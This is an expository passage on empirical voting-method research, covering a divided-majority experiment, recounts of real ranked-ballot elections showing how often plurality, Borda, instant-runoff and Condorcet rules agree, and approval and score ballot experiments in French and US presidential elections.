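Unlike Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier's participants, those in Granic's *The Problem of the Divided Majority* (2016) could react to earlier results. The 336 participants voted in groups of seven. Three members of each group wanted option B, which the other four liked least. Two of those four wanted A and two wanted C. Everyone's second choice was D, worth 80 points to each person, compared with 100 for their favourite. D is the Condorcet winner and B the Condorcet loser.

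Each group held eight elections and saw the result after every one. Participants then joined new groups for a second series of eight, and later for a third. Some participants knew everyone's preferences, while others knew only their own. The table shows how often B and D won.

| Winner | Preferences | Plurality | Approval voting | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, the compromise | Known | 54% | 75% | 73% |
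| D, the compromise | Unknown | 9% | 62% | 72% |
| B, the minority's favourite | Known | 35% | 17% | 7% |
| B, the minority's favourite | Unknown | 47% | 24% | 9% |

When people knew each other's preferences, groups using plurality learned with practice to elect D about as often as groups using the other methods. In the last election, D won in 75 percent of groups under plurality, 79 percent under approval voting and 85 percent under the Borda count, and these differences were not significant. When preferences were unknown, D still won only 38 percent of the last elections under plurality. The majority learned to defeat B, but often by uniting behind A or C.

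Plurality voters had trouble finding D because it was nobody's favourite. If everyone votes sincerely in the first election, D gets no votes, so the result doesn't show that everyone would accept it. Under the other two methods, D's popularity can be visible from the first election.

This suggests that Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier's design helped plurality by showing participants everyone's payoffs, which makes a compromise easier to find, but hurt it by not letting them learn from previous results. In Granic's experiment, equity and efficiency do not conflict, because D offers both equal payments and the highest total. That may be why approval voting and the Borda count agreed so well.

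The Borda count elected D most of the time, even though only 42.0 percent of ballots were sincere with known preferences and 46.5 percent with unknown ones. On between a fifth and a quarter of ballots, voters ranked their favourite first but raised their least preferred option above last place, usually to push D down the ranking. On about as many, they ranked their favourite second, nearly always behind D, to stop a worse option from winning. Granic concludes that the two tactics largely cancelled each other out. More than half of the Borda participants used both at different times.

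### Money, wording and untested methods

Paying people makes their interests measurable, but voters in real disputes rarely know exactly what each option is worth to everyone else. Disagreements about values may not have an obvious equal split or a total payoff to maximise. Field experiments at national elections involve real preferences, but researchers can't observe them directly.

Some evidence suggests that the contrast between plurality and the Borda count extends beyond payoffs. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) measures how close each method's winner comes to being acceptable if every group has veto power in proportion to its size. On real preference data, the Borda count did best among the standard methods, ahead of instant-runoff voting, and plurality did worst. The comparison did not include approval voting.

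The exact percentages also depend on the payoffs and the wording of the instructions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which they called some participants "cooperators" and others "competitors". In a society where efficiency benefited only a minority, the equal option won 80.6 percent of plurality elections among cooperators and 55.6 percent among competitors. Where efficiency benefited a majority, the figures were 19.4 and 5.6 percent. The wording had no significant effect under approval voting.

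None of these experiments tested score voting. If people rated options in proportion to their payoffs, score voting would elect efficiency in Societies 2, 3 and 4 when the groups are equal, because that option has the highest total. Real voters might exaggerate their ratings, which could change the result.

The experiments also used ordinary approval voting instead of CAV, so they didn't count disapprovals, which could change the result in Society 3. Suppose six voters each approve of their top two options, stay neutral on the third and disapprove of the last two. Efficiency beats equity by 4 approvals to 2, but group 3's two disapprovals reduce efficiency's CAV total to 2, tying it with equity.

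Participants had to rank every option under the Borda count, whereas the modified Borda count (MBC) lets voters stop early. *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (Lieberman and Jones, 2026) shows that when a Borda method elects several winners, "optimistic" scoring of unranked candidates encourages burying, while "pessimistic" scoring encourages voters to leave candidates out. With a single winner, the MBC is equivalent to optimistic scoring, so letting voters stop early may do little to discourage burying.

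## How often do voting rules agree on real ranked ballots?

In most real elections with ranked ballots, the common counting rules elect the same candidate. Researchers check this by recounting the same ballots under several rules. Unlike in the COVID-19 experiment, each person votes only once, so any difference in the results comes from the counting rule.

An agreement rate is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two rules often elect the same candidate by chance. For elections with three candidates, mathematicians can calculate this baseline exactly.

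### A baseline for three candidates

To find out whether all scoring rules elect the same candidate, we need to check only the two extremes, plurality (λ = 0) and anti-plurality (λ = 1). If a candidate has F first places and S second places, the score is

F + λS = (1 − λ) × F + λ × (F + S)

A candidate's plurality score is F and their anti-plurality score is F + S, so their score under any other scoring rule is a weighted average of the two. A candidate who leads on both scores also leads on any average of them. If different candidates lead on the two scores, as in the 42-40-18 example, plurality and anti-plurality elect different winners. The same reasoning applies to each pair of candidates, so all scoring rules produce the same full ranking exactly when plurality and anti-plurality do.

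Wilson and Pritchard (2012), in *Probability Calculations Under the IAC Hypothesis*, calculated how often plurality and anti-plurality elect the same candidate in large three-candidate elections. They assumed "impartial anonymous culture" (IAC), under which every possible division of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. Each division consists of six shares that add up to 1, so it can be treated as a point in a five-dimensional shape with a volume of 1/120. The divisions in which candidate A wins under both rules fill a volume of 113/77,760, or 113/648 of the whole. Multiplying by three, because B or C could win instead, gives 113/216, or 52.3 percent.

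| Rules compared | Same winner | Same full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality and Borda | 82.4% | 56.5% |
| Borda and anti-plurality | 68.7% | 56.5% |
| Plurality and anti-plurality (and so all scoring rules) | 52.3% | 29.6% |

The bottom row is low mainly because it includes anti-plurality, which hardly anyone proposes using. Plurality and the Borda count agree on the winner in more than four-fifths of these elections, even though the model doesn't make voters agree with each other. A similar figure for real elections would therefore not be very impressive.

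### The psychologists' elections

The American Psychological Association (APA) elects its president with ranked ballots, and researchers often use data from its elections because thousands of people rank the same five candidates. In *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods*, Regenwetter, Kim and colleagues (2007) compared the Condorcet, Borda and plurality results of four of these elections and found much more agreement than they expected from a literature that concentrates on worst cases.

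The APA's 2007 election was an exception. Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023) recounted its 13,318 ballots in *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*. James Bray won under the association's instant-runoff rules and would have won under plurality. Bray was also the Condorcet winner, but only 51 percent of the voters who ranked Bray or the closest rival preferred Bray. The rival would have won under the Borda count, by 39,518 points to 39,424.

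With 5 points for a first place and 4 for a second, Bray leads by 249 points on those two ranks. The rival gains 343 points on Bray in the lower ranks, partly by appearing on 204 more ballots. The final difference is less than a quarter of one percent, so treating unranked candidates slightly differently might have changed the Borda winner.

### Recounting hundreds of elections

Calia and colleagues recounted 521 single-winner elections under five voting rules. Of these elections, 452 were political, mostly in the United States, and the other 69 came from a collection of ballots from trade unions and similar organisations. The rules were plurality, the Borda count, instant-runoff voting, Condorcet's method and Baldwin's method, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest Borda points. All five elected the same candidate in 85.4 percent of the elections.

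Some of this agreement comes from uncompetitive elections, such as Hawaii's 2020 Democratic presidential primary, which Joe Biden won easily after Bernie Sanders had withdrawn. Disagreements were concentrated in elections where the top two candidates had similar Borda scores. Plurality and the Borda count agreed in 76.8 percent of the 69 union elections, which Calia and colleagues suspect were generally closer, compared with 91.4 percent of the political elections.

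Short ballots also make agreement more likely. Across 430 of the elections, 41.8 percent of voters ranked only one candidate and 26.4 percent filled in the whole ballot. If everyone ranked only one candidate, all the rules would elect the plurality winner, whatever voters thought of the others. High agreement can therefore mean that the ballots contain too little information for the rules to produce different winners.

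Fox and Bruyns cite a study by McCune and McCune, also of American ranked-choice elections, in which plurality and a version of the Borda count agreed only about 76 percent of the time. The agreement rate depends on which elections researchers include and how they treat unranked candidates.

Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, avoided the problem of short ballots by collecting 7,582 "elections" from sports results, music charts and league tables. In their Formula 1 data, for example, each race in a season counts as a voter who ranks the drivers by finishing time. For their main comparisons, they drew 500 elections from each of 12 datasets, and each election had 15 candidates, 30 voters and complete rankings. Agreement between pairs of rules ranged from 74 percent for plurality and the Borda count to 96 percent for instant-runoff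 voting and a two-round runoff.

The table compares these two studies with the three-candidate baseline. The last three rows count only elections that have a Condorcet winner.

| | Baseline (Wilson and Pritchard) | Mostly political elections (Calia and colleagues) | Sports, charts and league tables (Boehmer and Schaar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality and Borda elect the same candidate | 82.4% | 89.4% | 74% |
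| A Condorcet winner exists | 93.8% | 99.0% | 86% |
| Plurality elects the Condorcet winner | 88.1% | 91.3% | 88% |
| Borda elects the Condorcet winner | 91.1% | 94.8% | 88% |
| Instant runoff elects the Condorcet winner | Not calculated | 98.4% | 94% |

Plurality and the Borda count agree more often in the real elections than in the baseline, even though many of those elections have more than three candidates. They agree less often in the sports and chart data, where 15 candidates compete for 30 first places and one or two votes can decide the plurality winner.

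Voting rules agree much less on full rankings than on winners. Boehmer and Schaar measured how similar two rankings are on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Most pairs of rules averaged below 0.5, including every pair that involved plurality. The plurality pairs scored low partly because plurality can't separate the many candidates who have few or no first places.

### Why the rules usually agree

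Most real elections have a Condorcet winner, and most rules usually elect that candidate. An election can have only one Condorcet winner, so any two rules that elect this candidate agree. Among the elections with a Condorcet winner that Calia and colleagues studied, plurality fails to elect that candidate 8.7 percent of the time and the Borda count fails 5.2 percent of the time, so the two rules agree in at least 86.1 percent of these elections.

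Boehmer and Schaar tested this explanation by looking separately at elections without a Condorcet winner. Agreement fell by 27 to 48 percentage points for every pair of rules except the two runoff methods, which still agreed 82 percent of the time. The three-candidate baseline shows the same pattern. We calculate from Wilson and Pritchard's probabilities that all scoring rules and all Condorcet methods elect the same candidate in 53 percent of elections with a Condorcet winner, but only 25 percent of those without one.

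Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted how often a Condorcet winner exists in four collections of ranked ballots:

| Collection | Elections | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, including 28 APA elections | 538 | 99.63% |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 98.69% |
| Australian states and cities | 328 | 100% |
| Polls on a free website | 22,309 | 73.62% |

The website's polls with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 voters and nine options, while the American elections averaged about 70,000 voters and five candidates. Two options can easily tie head to head in a small group, and a tie prevents either from being a Condorcet winner. In the sports and chart data, 8 percent of the elections had a candidate who tied with at least one rival and lost to none. Results from large public elections may therefore be a poor guide to committees and online polls.

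Only two of the 538 American elections had no Condorcet winner. One was the 2022 Oakland school director election, in which fixed points and the modified Borda count (MBC) elect different candidates. The other was a 2021 Minneapolis city council election. In head-to-head comparisons, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Worlobah had the most first choices and won under instant-runoff rules, but Fox and Bruyns found that Arab would have won under every version of the Borda count they tried.

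Condorcet winners are evidently common even when preferences are not single-peaked, that is, when voters and candidates don't fit on a single line from left to right. Single-peaked preferences would explain why these winners are so common, because they guarantee a Condorcet winner, apart from ties. But Boehmer and Schaar found that only 1.3 percent of their elections were single-peaked, and they report that Regenwetter and colleagues found no evidence of such a structure in the APA elections either.

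In 228 of the 421 American elections that Fox and Bruyns studied, more than half of the voters ranked the same candidate first. That candidate wins under plurality, instant-runoff voting and every Condorcet method, so only rules such as the Borda count can elect someone else.

The largest study of this kind reached a similar conclusion. In 2024 and 2025, the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy analysed about 4,000 elections with ranked ballots, roughly half of them political elections in the United States, Australia and Scotland. It found that instant-runoff voting and Condorcet methods elect the same candidate in the overwhelming majority of cases, so choosing between them would make little practical difference. It also judged them the best methods, because they are less prone to spoiler effects and less likely to elect fringe candidates. But plurality disagreed with the other rules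 most often in the elections that Calia and colleagues recounted.

### How much the version of the Borda count matters

Fox and Bruyns applied five versions of the Borda count to their 421 elections from 2004 to 2023. Three are the MBC, fixed points and averaging. The other two use averaging for unranked candidates and put larger gaps between the top ranks. With six candidates, the "quadratic" version gives 16, 11, 7, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the "exponential" version gives 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

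| Version | Condorcet winner loses | Some voters could gain by ranking fewer candidates |
|---|---|---|
| MBC | 5.5% | Never |
| Fixed points | 4.8% | 46.6% |
| Averaging | 3.1% | 22.3% |
| Quadratic | 3.3% | 17.8% |
| Exponential | 2.6% | 12.1% |

All five versions elected the same candidate in 384 elections, or 91 percent. The three that use averaging agreed in nearly 96 percent, although their points differ considerably. How a version treats unranked candidates therefore seems to matter at least as much as how it spaces the points, perhaps because so many voters rank only one candidate.

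The MBC never rewards voters for shortening their ballots, but it is the most likely to reject a Condorcet winner. If a Condorcet winner's supporters rank nobody else, each contributes only 1 point, even though their ballots count fully in every head-to-head comparison. However, the difference between 5.5 and 3.1 percent is only about ten elections.

Fixed points can overturn a majority even when there are only two candidates. In a 2018 council election in San Leandro, California, Aguilar had 11,902 first choices and Thomas had 11,358. With 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for an unranked candidate, Thomas wins by 30,286 points to 30,226, because more of Aguilar's supporters than Thomas's gave the other candidate a second-place point. With two candidates, the MBC and averaging always agree with plurality, so Aguilar wins under both.

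### Are polarised electorates an exception?

Voting rules can disagree on real ranked ballots. In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, three rules elect three different candidates. Kurt Wright, a Republican, had the most first choices and so wins under plurality. Bob Kiss of the left-wing Progressive Party won under instant-runoff voting, which the city used. Andy Montroll, a Democrat, would have beaten Kiss by 54 percent to 46 and Wright by 56 to 44 in head-to-head contests, and he also wins under the Borda count. Burlington voted to repeal instant-runoff voting the following year, but later brought it back for council elections.

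In August 2022, Alaska held a special election for its seat in the US House of Representatives. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, won under instant-runoff rules against two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. From the ballot counts that Fox and Bruyns give, we can calculate each candidate's share of first and last places:

| Candidate | Ranked first | Ranked below both others |
|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 40% | 33% |
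| Palin | 31% | 33% |
| Begich | 29% | 4% |

The remaining ballots named only one candidate, so they don't show who the voter liked least. Begich was nearly a consensus candidate, and the other two were polarising. In line with Barbaro's model, plurality elects Peltola, while Begich is the Condorcet winner and wins under all five versions of the Borda count.

These cases are famous because they are unusual, so they don't tell us how often polarisation leads to disagreement. Polarisation alone isn't enough to make the rules disagree. If 55 percent of voters rank the candidates in one order and the other 45 percent rank them in exactly the opposite order, the larger group's favourite wins under plurality, the Borda count and every Condorcet method. In both Burlington and Alaska, a third group was large enough to decide between the other two.

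In Boehmer and Schaar's most divided dataset, 12 measures of quality of life act as voters, each ranking 216 cities. Some of the measures conflict, since large cities tend to have both good healthcare and bad pollution. Only 37 percent of the elections drawn from these rankings had a Condorcet winner. Plurality elected that winner 46 percent of the time, and the Borda count did so at least 77 percent of the time. The rules agreed less than in any of the other datasets. But the measures conflict in various ways and don't form two opposed groups, so the low agreement could come from general disorder in the rankings. All 500 elections also draw on the same 12 measures.

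*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* studies polarisation more directly, using simulations based on the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans. The researchers placed 100,001 voters for each state on a line from −0.5 to 0.5, based on how liberal or conservative survey respondents say they are. This usually produces clusters of liberals, moderates and conservatives. To create more polarised electorates with only two clusters, they moved moderates who identify with a party towards that party's side. They then picked three or four voters at random as candidates and repeated this 100,000 times for each state and set of assumptions.

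More than 99 percent of all simulated elections had a Condorcet winner, so polarisation along a single line doesn't remove the main reason why rules agree. It could still make some rules less likely to elect the Condorcet winner. The table shows the winner's average distance from the median voter in elections with four candidates. In the "realistic" version, some voters rank only the candidates close to them, some stay at home, and all voters misjudge the candidates' positions slightly.

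| Rule | Two clusters, ideal | Three clusters, ideal | Two clusters, realistic | Three clusters, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | 0.101 | 0.086 | 0.173 | 0.133 |
| Borda (fixed points) | 0.122 | 0.099 | 0.166 | 0.130 |
| Instant runoff | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.183 | 0.144 |
| Plurality | 0.197 | 0.156 | 0.203 | 0.175 |

Under ideal conditions, polarisation widens the gap between plurality and the Condorcet method, which is 0.096 with two clusters and 0.070 with three. Under the realistic assumptions the pattern reverses, and the gap is 0.030 with two clusters and 0.042 with three. The gap is smaller than under ideal conditions mostly because the Condorcet method elects less central candidates. A voter who ranks neither of two candidates does not affect the comparison between them, so a centrist can lose head-to-head contests they would have won with complete ballots.

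Two voting rules can have similar averages on this measure and still often elect different candidates. In one set of simulations for Michigan, with three clusters and realistic voters, the instant-runoff and Condorcet winners are almost equally far from the median on average, at 0.116 and 0.122, but they are different candidates in about 35 percent of the elections. This is because instant-runoff voting more often favours liberal-leaning moderates, while the Condorcet method more often favours conservative-leaning ones. The rules disagree far more often here than in the real elections, and they do so in the less polarised version of the electorate. So the simulations don't establish that polarisation makes rules disagree more often when voters behave realistically.

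### Approvals, ratings and campaigns

We can't work out from ranked ballots how often combined approval voting (CAV) or score voting would agree with the other methods, because the ballots contain neither approvals nor ratings. Calia and colleagues suggest counting a candidate as approved by every voter who ranked them, in which case Bray's rival would have won the 2007 APA election by 10,914 approvals to 10,710. But voters may rank a candidate they dislike to put them above someone worse. Rankings also don't show where voters would set their cut-offs, which decided the winner in the 100-voter example.

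A recount also assumes that people would have filled in their ballots the same way under another rule. Most of the American voters were using instant-runoff voting, under which ranking a second choice can't hurt the first. If those elections had used fixed points, a second choice could have hurt the first, and campaigns might have encouraged their supporters to rank fewer candidates.

In the Alaska election, Palin urged her supporters to rank nobody else, and 36 percent of them did, even though this had little benefit under instant-runoff rules. According to *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, if about 8,500 more had done the same, Peltola would have replaced Begich as the Condorcet winner, and plurality, instant-runoff voting and the Condorcet method would all have elected her.

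## Do approval and score ballots change the results of national elections?

In experiments at French presidential elections, approval and score ballots have usually produced the same winner as the official vote but a different order below first place. Researchers invite people to fill in these extra ballots just after they vote. The ballots are voluntary and don't count toward the official result.

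### French presidential elections

In French presidential elections, the top two candidates go to a runoff if nobody gets more than half the votes in the first round. In 2002, the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen unexpectedly came second, behind the conservative president, Jacques Chirac, eliminating the Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin.

Jean-François Laslier and Karine Van der Straeten held an approval vote that day in the village of Gy-les-Nonains and the university town of Orsay, and described it in another article called *Approval Voting* (2003). More than three-quarters of those who had voted took part, and these 2,597 people approved of 3.15 of the 16 candidates on average. Le Pen got 33 percent approval in the village and 12 percent in Orsay, so neither place was representative of France. The researchers therefore extrapolated the results to the whole country.

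Later experiments used a simpler correction. *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2014) reports on 2,340 voters in three towns who filled in an approval ballot and a score ballot in 2012. Of those who also revealed their official vote, 41.1 percent had chosen the Socialist François Hollande, compared with 28.6 percent of voters nationally. The researchers therefore gave the ballots of Hollande voters a weight of 28.6/41.1, or about 0.7, and weighted the other candidates' voters in the same way. *Retelling the Story of the 2017 French Presidential Election* (Baujard and Lebon, 2020) applies the same correction to 3,812 approval ballots from four cities.

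The table gives the official first-round results and the estimated national approvals for the leading candidates. Marine Le Pen, who ran in 2012 and 2017, is Jean-Marie Le Pen's daughter.

| Year | Official first round | Approval voting |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Chirac 20%, J.-M. Le Pen 17%, Jospin 16%, Bayrou 7% | Chirac 37%, Jospin 33%, Bayrou 27%, J.-M. Le Pen 25% |
| 2012 | Hollande 29%, Sarkozy 27%, M. Le Pen 18%, Mélenchon 11%, Bayrou 9% | Hollande 49%, Sarkozy 40%, Bayrou 39%, Mélenchon 39%, M. Le Pen 27% |
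| 2017 | Macron 24%, M. Le Pen 21%, Fillon 20%, Mélenchon 20%, Hamon 6% | Macron 47%, Mélenchon 40%, Hamon 37%, Fillon 31%, M. Le Pen 29% |

The same candidate comes first under both methods each time, but the far-right candidate drops two or three places. In 2012, only 12 percent of people who voted for someone else approved of Marine Le Pen, compared with 33 percent for François Bayrou, a centrist. Baujard and colleagues call candidates like Le Pen "exclusive" and candidates like Bayrou "inclusive".

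Laslier and Van der Straeten estimated how well each candidate in 2002 turned approvals into official votes, with Chirac's figure set at 1. Le Pen's was 1.16 and Bayrou's was 0.49. In their model, someone who approved of only Chirac and Bayrou would vote for Chirac with probability 1/(1 + 0.49), or 67 percent. Bayrou therefore had much more support than his official result suggests.

According to Baujard and Lebon, approval voting changed the winner in 2007. *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting*, by Baujard and Igersheim, describes an experiment that year with 2,836 participants at six polling stations. The paper also reproduces a newspaper cartoon inspired by the results in one village, in which Nicolas Sarkozy, who won the official election, asks a mirror who the best president is and Bayrou answers, "It's not you."

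Changes below first place wouldn't affect who wins if approval voting replaced both rounds, but they could if it replaced only the first. Chirac would then have faced Jospin in 2002, and Emmanuel Macron would have faced the left-wing Jean-Luc Mélenchon in 2017. We can't tell from the experiments who would have won those runoffs. In 2012 the finalists would have been the same.

### Score ballots in 2012

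Each of the three towns in the 2012 experiment used a different scale for its score ballot. After weighting, the main candidates ranked as follows:

| Candidate | Official | Approval | 0, 1, 2 | 0 to 20 | −1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollande (Socialist) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sarkozy (conservative) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Le Pen (far right) | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Mélenchon (left) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
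| Bayrou (centrist) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Joly (Green) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Score voting hurts Sarkozy and Le Pen more than approval voting does. About half the voters gave each of them the lowest grades, and few gave them a middle grade.

Hollande did well under every method because 30 percent of the people who voted for someone else approved of him and because he benefited from tactical voting in the official election. On the 0 to 20 scale, 8.8 percent of participants gave their highest grade to someone other than the candidate they had officially voted for, and half of them had voted for Hollande.

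The ranking below Hollande depends heavily on the weighting. In the unweighted approval results, Mélenchon is second and Sarkozy fifth, because few of Sarkozy's voters took part. The weights correct for this only if those who took part approve of the same candidates as those who did not. If Sarkozy's more open-minded supporters were more willing to try a new ballot, the weighted results exaggerate how many of his voters approve of other candidates.

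Researchers have also used this design outside France. Carlos Alós-Ferrer, for example, ran a similar approval voting experiment in the German town of Messel in January 2008.

### The 2016 US presidential election

In 2016, Donald Trump won the US presidency although Hillary Clinton received almost three million more votes. The Electoral College chooses the president, and nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who comes first there. In *Comparing Voting Methods*, Igersheim, Durand and colleagues (2022) studied whom Americans would have elected with other kinds of ballots.

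The researchers used an online survey from the last six days before the election. The Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, commissioned it. The polling company GfK drew the sample from a panel meant to represent American adults and weighted the answers by age, sex, education, income, ethnicity and region. The researchers removed 20 people whose answers made no sense, which left 2,347.

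A random half of the sample saw the four main candidates: Clinton, Trump, the Libertarian Gary Johnson and Jill Stein of the Green Party. The other half also saw five people who had lost in the primaries, had decided not to run or were on the ballot in only some states. They included Bernie Sanders, the runner-up for the Democratic nomination, and Ted Cruz, the runner-up for the Republican one. Everyone voted by plurality, approval voting, score voting from 0 to 5, and instant-runoff voting with up to three ranks, in random order. The winners were:

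| Method | Four candidates | Nine candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Clinton | Clinton |
| Instant runoff | Clinton | Clinton |
| Approval voting | Clinton | Clinton or Sanders |
| Score voting | Clinton | Sanders |

With the four main candidates, all the methods elect Clinton. Trump won officially because votes were counted state by state, so his victory is not evidence about the effect of the ballot type. The survey is far too small to work out who would have won each state under approval or score voting.

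The methods disagree only when Sanders is an option. The table shows how the four leading candidates did in the group that saw all nine:

| | Clinton | Trump | Sanders | Cruz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 31.4% | 27.8% | 20.0% | 9.7% |
| Approval voting | 39.8% | 33.7% | 39.3% | 21.5% |
| Score voting, average | 2.32 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 1.93 |

The approval vote is too close to call. Igersheim and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples from their data to see how much the result could vary by chance, and Clinton came first in only 60 percent of them. Sanders's lead under score voting is much clearer.

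Sanders did well because many of Clinton's supporters liked him too. Of the people who approved of Clinton, 52 percent also approved of Sanders, while only 4 percent approved of Trump. Clinton and Trump both received many 0s and 5s, whereas Sanders's ratings were spread more evenly.

To check whether people voted tactically, the researchers also asked respondents how much they "honestly" wanted each candidate to be elected, again from 0 to 5. Sanders averaged 2.35 and Clinton 2.11. More people gave at least a 1 to Sanders than to Clinton, and the same broadly holds for higher grades, except that Clinton received more 5s. Sanders therefore wins under almost any way of spacing the grades, but not if only 5s count, which is close to what plurality measures.

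Of the people who rated Clinton and Sanders differently on this question, 54 percent preferred Sanders. He also beat every other candidate, so he is the Condorcet winner. Instant-runoff voting would still elect Clinton if people ranked the candidates according to these honest ratings, because Sanders would be eliminated in third place.

But on the ranked ballots that people actually filled in, Clinton beats Sanders by 51 percent to 49 and is the Condorcet winner. One possible reason is that people who rated the two equally didn't affect the comparison of ratings, but had to put one above the other when they ranked both. If most of them chose Clinton, that could reverse the result. The type of ballot can therefore change who the Condorcet winner is, even with the same voters in the same week.

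### Why approval voting stayed closer to plurality

Americans approved of fewer candidates than French voters did. Among Americans, 49 percent of those who saw nine candidates approved of exactly one, as did 74 percent of those who saw four. In the 2012 French experiment, 25 percent of voters approved of exactly one, so the American approval vote was closer to a plurality vote.

French voters may approve of more candidates because they are used to first rounds with several serious contenders. Many Americans also knew little about the smaller candidates. In a 2016 Gallup poll, two-thirds didn't know who Johnson and Stein were.

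Adding five candidates cut Clinton's share from 48 to 31 percent under plurality and from 50 to 40 percent under approval voting, but barely changed her average score, which went from 2.33 to 2.32. People seem to have rated each candidate separately when scoring, whereas some approved of a candidate only if they saw nobody better. The four original candidates still finished in the same order under approval voting.

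### Do −1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 2 produce the same votes?

The marks −1, 0 and +1 in combined approval voting (CAV) are arithmetically equivalent to 0, 1 and 2, but people fill in ballots differently depending on which scale they use.

The first sign of this came in the 2012 experiment, where Le Pen finished fifth on the 0, 1, 2 scale and eighth on the −1, 0, 1 scale. In *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017) found that the average grade was 0.56 on the first scale and 0.82 on the second, once they had added 1 to each mark on the second.

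Part of this difference comes from how the researchers counted blanks. A blank was worth 0 on both scales, which is the lowest mark on the 0, 1, 2 scale but the middle mark on the −1, 0, 1 scale. Little-known candidates, whom many voters left blank, therefore gained automatically on the −1, 0, 1 scale. Baujard and Igersheim had chosen 0, 1, 2 for their 2007 experiment to avoid the risk of electing an unknown candidate.

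To get around the problem, Baujard and colleagues looked at the grades voters gave to candidates they had approved of on the other ballot, since voters are unlikely to leave those blank. On the −1, 0, 1 scale, 73 percent of voters gave the top mark to every candidate they approved of. On the 0, 1, 2 scale, 53 percent gave at least one of them the middle mark. Voters apparently wanted to give a positive number to every candidate they approved of, and 1 is the only positive number on the first scale.

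The 2017 experiment, reported in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020), is a cleaner test. It assigned the two ballots at random in the same polling stations in Strasbourg and counted a blank as the lowest mark on both. About 250 people used each scale. The table gives the average grades of eight of the 11 candidates, with 1 added to the marks on the −1, 0, 1 scale.

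| Candidate | 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 (plus 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mélenchon | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Hamon | 1.09 | 1.28 |
| Macron | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Poutou | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Fillon | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Dupont-Aignan | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Le Pen | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Cheminade | 0.14 | 0.37 |

The Socialist Benoît Hamon and all six minor candidates, including Poutou, Dupont-Aignan and Cheminade, did significantly better on the scale with a negative mark. Le Pen's grade hardly changed. Most people who didn't approve of her gave her the lowest mark whether it was 0 or −1, but many were reluctant to give −1 to a candidate they barely knew. A negative mark therefore hurts polarising candidates mainly by helping others overtake them.

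The leader also changes, from Mélenchon to Hamon. These are unweighted results from one city, and both leads are small enough to be due to chance. In the same experiment, Mélenchon came first on both the 0, 1, 2, 3 scale and the −1, 0, 1, 2 scale. Hollande also won on both three-level scales in 2012. There is good evidence that negative marks change the lower places, but not that they change the winner of a national election.

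CAV's results therefore depend partly on the numbers printed on the ballot, although its counting rule does not depend on them. CAV also counts blanks as 0, which gives little-known candidates a second advantage. In 2012, when both effects were present, the last-placed candidate's score rose from 13 to 45 percent of the winner's, again after adding 1 to each mark.

The labels also make it harder to compare CAV with score voting. If participants in the COVID-19 experiment were more reluctant to give a −1 under CAV than a 0 under score voting, the two methods could have elected different options for that reason rather than because score voting has more levels.

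### Longer scales

Longer scales had less effect. In the town of Hérouville-Saint-Clair, the 2017 experiment compared a scale from 0 to 3 with one from 0 to 5. The main candidates' average grades were about the same share of the maximum on both scales. Two little-known candidates, François Asselineau and Jacques Cheminade, did slightly but significantly better on the longer one.

Baujard and colleagues are more concerned about differences between voters. On the 0 to 3 scale, 84 percent of people used both the lowest and the highest grade, but on the 0 to 5 scale only 65 percent did. Many felt that no candidate deserved a 5. Someone whose grades range from 0 to 3 on the longer scale can put one candidate at most three points ahead of another, while someone who uses the whole scale can put one five points ahead.

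Very long scales may also cause more mistakes. In 2012, the researchers counted how many people approved of one candidate but gave a higher grade to another they had not approved of. Fewer than 4 percent did this on the three-level scales, compared with 8.9 percent on the 0 to 20 scale. Even the higher figure suggests that most people's approvals and grades are consistent when they fill in both ballots at the same time.

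### How well do these ballots predict real votes?

The US survey's plurality results overstated Clinton's lead over Trump. Among the four main candidates, she led him by seven percentage points in the survey but by two in the official vote. Johnson and Stein also did better in the survey than in the election, possibly because some of their supporters feared wasting a real vote. Errors of this size matter little for Sanders's large lead under score voting, but they are much bigger than the half-point gap between Clinton and Sanders in the approval vote.

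People might also vote more tactically if the ballots counted. Under score voting, voters have the most influence when they use only the highest and lowest grades. In Hérouville-Saint-Clair, only 12 percent of people did this on the 0 to 3 scale and 4.5 percent on the 0 to 5 scale. The researchers expect that parties and the media would teach voters to be more tactical if France adopted the method.

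The US survey may show such behaviour. People gave Sanders 0.3 points more on the score ballot than when asked how much they honestly wanted him elected. Among those who honestly gave Clinton a 5 and Sanders less, the difference was 0.65. They may have exaggerated their support for Sanders to help defeat Trump. But the scale ran from "worse" to "better" on the score ballot, and from not wanting the candidate elected to wanting it very much on the other question. Some people may have thought Sanders was a good candidate without strongly wanting him to win.

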